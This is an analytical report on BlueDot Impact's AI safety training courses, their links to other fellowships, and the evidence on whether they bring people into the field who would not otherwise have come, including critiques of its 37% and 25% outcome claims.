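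In a separate experiment, staff chose the problem before looking for a founder. They spent three weeks studying stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics and interviewed more than 50 experts. They reasoned that a lockdown against a very deadly disease would hold only while people had food, water and power at home. Workers in those industries would stay away if they feared infecting their families, and those industries had no stockpile of masks. Reusable respirators would protect workers better than disposable masks and cost less over several months. Staff knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time, and estimated that stockpiles for North America could cost $1 billion to $20 billion. They sought experienced entrepreneurs because they believed past success was the best predictor of future success.

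The Deep Field Fellowship is for people who have decided to work on AI full-time but are new to the field or know only one part of it. Fellows spend eight weeks together in San Francisco, and BlueDot Impact pays for flights, housing and food. According to BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, the next round runs from 1 February to 26 March 2027. The fellowship gives newcomers far more time than a 25-hour course and doesn't require them to have a company in mind.

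### A first step towards other programmes and jobs

Other organisations treat a BlueDot course as an introduction to AI safety. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step into the field. *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!* (2026) gives completing a BlueDot or university course as an example of such a step. *Alignment and AI Safety*, a personal career guide, puts the BlueDot course first, then engineering practice, then supervised research at a programme such as MATS or Pivotal, and finally a job.

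BlueDot Impact has links with some of these programmes. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, joined BlueDot Impact's online session *Inside Pivotal* to discuss what strong applicants look like. Erwan also mentors at MATS, where he helps people found AI safety companies or start field-building projects, according to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*.

Staff look for promising people during the technical course and introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship leaders. BlueDot Impact also says that all the major AI companies and governments recruit from its community, but it gives no details to support this sweeping claim. There is modest evidence from one employer, whose application form for *Program Manager*, a post in San Francisco, asked candidates whether they had taken a BlueDot course, alongside questions about studying machine learning. The employer evidently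 considered the course relevant, but the form does not show how much it counted.

Organisations with an interest in the few individual careers on record selected all of them. Coefficient Giving, BlueDot Impact's main known funder, features Alexandra Souly, a software engineer who worked on cloud automation at Microsoft. After taking a BlueDot course, Souly decided to move into AI safety research. A Coefficient grant then let her leave her job and paid for a master's degree, which BlueDot Impact's own career grants would not usually cover.

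BlueDot Impact chose the other examples. Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz left jobs as quantitative analysts at Bank of America to build Exona, and they tell their story on BlueDot Impact's podcast, *BlueDot Stories* (2025). In governance, the mid-2024 job advert credits alumni with helping to develop Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policies, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. The advert doesn't name them, so outsiders cannot check what the course contributed. The podcast also features Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra, who went from a politics degree and 700 job rejections to managing AI ethics and safety at Google DeepMind. She may not be an alumna, however, since some guests simply work in the field.

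Local groups use the curricula too. In November 2026 AI Safety Montréal began a free AGI Strategy course for 10 to 12 people, who meet in person for five three-hour sessions on Monday evenings. They study BlueDot Impact's English readings but can hold the discussion in French. The group selects its own participants and says this is not an official BlueDot course. Another organiser, who wrote *I made an AI safety fellowship*, turned BlueDot Impact's discussion materials into slides and shared them for others to adapt. The organiser praised the readings but recommended adding a video by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on building a language model from scratch, because some students had found that session the most valuable.

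## Do the courses bring people into AI safety who would not have come anyway?

The counterfactual impact of a course is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a software engineer takes a BlueDot course in March and starts a job in AI safety in September. If she would otherwise have stayed in her old career, the course's impact includes all her later work in the field. If she was already planning the move and would have made it a year later, the course brought it forward by a year. If she would have got the same job in September anyway, the course only selected someone who was already entering the field. A list of alumni and their employers doesn't show which of these happened.

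Her career change also adds very little to the field if another applicant would have done the job equally well.

BlueDot has fairly good evidence that many people from its early courses went on to work in AI safety, but much weaker evidence about how many of them would not have done so without the courses.

### What participants reported in 2021

The 83 respondents to Erwan's summer 2021 survey put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% on average before the course and 68% after it. Erwan called this a 10% increase, meaning about ten percentage points. The starting figure matters as much as the rise, because a course can do little to redirect people who already think they will probably enter the field.

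About 42% of survey respondents had become more concerned about AI risk, some because they had realised how few people were working on it. Another 49% reported no change, and 5% had become less concerned.

Erwan asked for the "before" and "after" figures in the same survey because applicants competing for a place have a reason to exaggerate their interest. This was sensible, and it also meant that people gave both answers with the same understanding of what such a career involves. But they had to remember what they had thought months earlier, and someone who has just spent seven weeks on a subject may recall being less committed than they were, since this makes the time look well spent. Half the participants also didn't answer. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise across the whole round would be about five points.

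In written comments, one participant said they would probably not have taken AI safety seriously without the course. Another already intended to leave their job to spend more time on the subject, and said the weekly sessions made it easier to plan their departure. A third had toyed with the idea of an AI safety career for five years and decided it was not right for them, which is a useful result that a count of jobs would miss. Erwan picked these comments by hand, so they don't show how common each effect was.

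### The study of the 2022 course

BlueDot's best evidence is its study of the 342 people accepted for the 2022 alignment course. BlueDot judged from their application forms and CVs that 18 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024, staff surveyed the alumni and searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They counted 123 people working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

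Of those 105, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. In the survey, they said they found suitable roles sooner and were better prepared for them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot believed that "most of the 20" would not have been in the field without the course. By the end of its write-up, however, it credited the course with all 20.

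The published figure of 37% is also slightly too high, since 123 out of 342 is 36%. The 342 are people who were offered a place, although BlueDot calls those of them now in the field "graduates". BlueDot kept no reliable attendance records in 2022, so it could not check whether people who finished the course were more likely to enter the field than people who left after a week.

At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000. That is about £7,500 per person if the course redirected all 20, or £13,700 if it redirected only 11, the smallest number that counts as "most". BlueDot doesn't explain what the £440 includes. Even so, BlueDot could have overestimated the course's effect by a wide margin and the course could still have been good value, provided that the field needed the people and somebody could pay their salaries.

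There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 20. BlueDot compared people's plans from January 2022 with their work two years later, and ChatGPT came out in between. Somebody with no career plan in early 2022 could easily have chosen AI safety in 2023, when the subject was in the news and organisations were hiring. The 20 had also been interested enough in AI alignment to apply for a course on it. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Field Building Analysis*, a page whose summary was written by a language model, estimates that the field grew from 400 to 1,100 full-time workers between 2022 and 2025. The annual growth rates in the same summary would give fewer than 900, so the estimate is rough. But if the field grew at anything like that speed, some of the 20 would probably have joined it without the course.

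The figure could also be too low. Many people with tentative plans never act on them, so the course may have redirected some of the 85 people whom BlueDot counts only as sped up. BlueDot also doesn't estimate how much sooner the others started. If each of the 85 started six months earlier, the field gained about 42 years of work, a substantial benefit even if the course redirected nobody.

BlueDot's own staff decided who counted as working on AI safety and what each person would otherwise have done, and they did not publish the survey's response rate. They strengthened the study by searching public profiles, which let them find people who ignored the survey, but they could not learn from the profiles why those people had changed jobs.

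When Erwan posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, it received three comments. An alumnus was "proud to be among that 37%", another reader offered congratulations, and an automatic summary described the result as demonstrating the course's effectiveness. Nobody asked what happened to the 108 applicants who were not offered a place. Longterm Wiki's summary now credits training programmes with "37% career conversion", which is almost certainly the same figure. That 37% includes the 18 people who were in the field before the course began and the 85 who already hoped to join it. By BlueDot's own count, the course converted at most 20 of 342 people, or about 6%.

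### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts people into small research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an assessment from the research firm Arb, for which Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants from three online camps. They found that 21 had published their first work on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting camp projects. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields, so they had plausibly changed direction. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 each.

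BlueDot's 6% falls within that range, but BlueDot looked for full-time work, while Holton and Yagudin looked for publications. Neither study had a comparison group. Holton and Yagudin's assessment was also not entirely independent, because the camp's organisers paid $10,000 for it and commented on a draft, and Yagudin had attended the camp. Holton, who carried out the investigation, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had truly changed, but found several clear cases.

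In their survey, four of the 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal in starting alignment research. If the camp had no such effect on anyone who didn't respond, the rate across all participants would be 1.6%. Readers can't make the same calculation for BlueDot's study because they don't know how many alumni replied.

More than one programme can also take credit for the same person. AI Safety Camp's organisers list a founder of BlueDot among their alumni's achievements. One commenter on the assessment had left a job, done the camp and AGI Safety Fundamentals at the same time, and then gone to MATS. All three programmes could count this person as a success, so adding up their successes could overstate how many researchers the field gained.

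### The 25% claim and the 2026 audit

BlueDot Impact now states on its website that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. It does not define an impactful role or explain how it calculated the figure. In an earlier job advert, it claimed that around 1,000 of about 5,000 people trained, or 20%, were in "high-impact jobs", but it gave no time frame or method.

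The 25% cannot mean that a quarter of everyone who has taken a course now works full-time on AI safety. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, and the introduction to an interview with Erwan, which BlueDot Impact published in October 2026, gives the size of the whole field as "something like two to three thousand people". Either "graduates" are a much smaller group than alumni, or "impactful roles" include many roles other than full-time AI safety jobs. Both definitions would be reasonable, but prospective students need to know which one BlueDot used.

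In a 2026 audit of 17 talent programmes, a professional evaluator new to AI safety criticised the claim. The evaluator looked for basic information about how each programme had measured its results.

| What programmes had published | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
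| The response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside their headline figure | 2 |

The evaluator pointed out that BlueDot gave no definition, denominator or method for its 25% figure, despite its large budget. But the evaluator was a little unfair in claiming that every programme that discussed counterfactual impact relied on what participants reported. BlueDot's 2022 study also compared plans written before the course with later careers. That is better than asking people to remember their plans, but it doesn't show what similar people did without the course.

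### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed out

The evaluator proposed a way to measure the courses' effect without rejecting anyone at random. Suppose staff score applications out of 100 and accept everyone who gets at least 70. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are about equally strong, but only the one with 71 takes the course. If many more people from just above the cutoff than from just below it are working in AI safety 18 months later, the course is probably the reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Programmes already have the scores, and most applicants' careers are on LinkedIn, but programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way.

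BlueDot offered places to about three-quarters of its applicants in 2022, although the evaluator assumed that all 17 programmes reject most of theirs. That leaves only 108 rejected applicants for comparison, many of them probably well below the admission cutoff. With 50 people on each side of the cutoff, the gap between the two groups would have to reach about 18 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. BlueDot's 20 redirected people amount to a gap of six points, and reliably detecting a gap that small would take nearly 1,000 people on each side. The gap at 18 months might be larger, because it would also include people who would have come anyway but came sooner because of the course.

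Later rounds offer more data. Jones reported that LinkedIn adverts for the June 2024 course cost about £76 per application and £228 per accepted application, so BlueDot accepted about one in three of the people who applied through the adverts. By combining its monthly rounds, BlueDot could probably find enough narrowly rejected applicants for a comparison on its own, which a research fellowship with 15 or 60 places could not.

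Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would understate the course's effect, because some rejected applicants will reapply, read the public curriculum or join a local group that uses it. The comparison also would not measure the effect on the strongest applicants, since no programme rejects them. A commenter from ML4Good thought this was a serious gap, because its bootcamps are mostly for the best three of 15 participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. The evaluator replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Data from MATS gives this some support, as 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend.

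### How the programmes replied

A MATS staff member answered that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field quickly, and that many of them would have entered it eventually. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years will value even six months of extra work. The evaluator agreed that speed was worth paying for and noted that the same comparison could measure it by tracking how long each person took to find a first role.

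Other commenters argued that selection itself is useful. Employers have limited time to assess candidates, so a programme that identifies able people saves them work even if it changes nobody's career. BlueDot does this when it introduces promising participants to hiring managers. The evaluator accepted the point and suggested asking those managers what they would have spent to find the same person. The percentage of graduates in jobs doesn't measure speed or screening, though both are good reasons to fund a course.

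The same MATS staff member said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results, and that it has probably done the same for its other large grantees. Coefficient Giving is BlueDot's main known funder, so it may have better evidence than the public does. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

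BlueDot has not replied in the forum discussion, and none of its blog posts between April and November 2026 has a title that suggests an answer. The nearest thing to an answer is Jones's 2024 explanation that measuring BlueDot's effect directly was "very difficult", and that results would be slow to appear even with perfect information because many graduates need further training. Staff therefore tracked attendance, ratings and projects, while an internal project tried to get closer to measuring the effect itself. Tracking attendance, ratings and projects can help staff improve a course, but it doesn't show whether the course brought people into the field, because those who would have come anyway may also attend every session and write good projects.

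### Self-starters, AGI hype and a shortage of senior people

If the early critics were right that able people could teach themselves, the courses mostly save people time. The 2022 figures fit that view, since 85 of the 105 newcomers already wanted to enter the field. Bernardi saw benefits beyond saving time. He argued that a growing field eventually needs more people than the few who will work through everything alone, and that seeing the existing ideas laid out helps newcomers notice what is missing.

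The worry that a course on AGI might encourage people to build it is harder to dismiss. Bernardi's reply that ChatGPT had already made AGI famous addresses publicity, but the courses also affect where people work. BlueDot Impact says its alumni work at companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both build frontier AI. The 2022 study does not report how many of the 123 worked at such companies, or on which teams. One researcher looked at a different group, more than 600 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, and quickly estimated that about 4.5% worked at frontier companies outside their safety teams. Some of them might have joined those companies anyway, so even an accurate figure would not show whether the fellowships had moved more people toward building AGI or away from it.

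The most pressing objection now is that the field may have enough newcomers. In the 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek expected 2,000–2,500 people to graduate from technical research fellowships that year alone, but found shortages of senior researchers to supervise them and of experienced operations staff and grantmakers. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the lack of supervisors was making organisations extremely selective. AI was making this worse by raising the standard for human researchers. According to Żurek, BlueDot's own research also pointed to a need for senior researchers. If several good juniors are already competing for each post, bringing in one more mainly changes who gets the job.

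Kairos, which runs the research programme SPAR, is more optimistic about early-career people. It now believes the most promising participants in its programmes need only about five to nine months to start having an impact, and it is expanding its support for university groups. But it also reported that applications to SPAR had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. With so many people trying to enter the field, a larger share of those who take an introductory course would probably have entered it without the course.

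Żurek wrote that openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. A course that persuaded one experienced manager to switch careers could therefore add more than one that persuaded several recent graduates. BlueDot's AGI Strategy course accepts people from any profession, so it could reach such managers. However, the median age of participants in the summer 2021 survey was 24, and the 2022 study doesn't give the age or seniority of the 123 people it counted.
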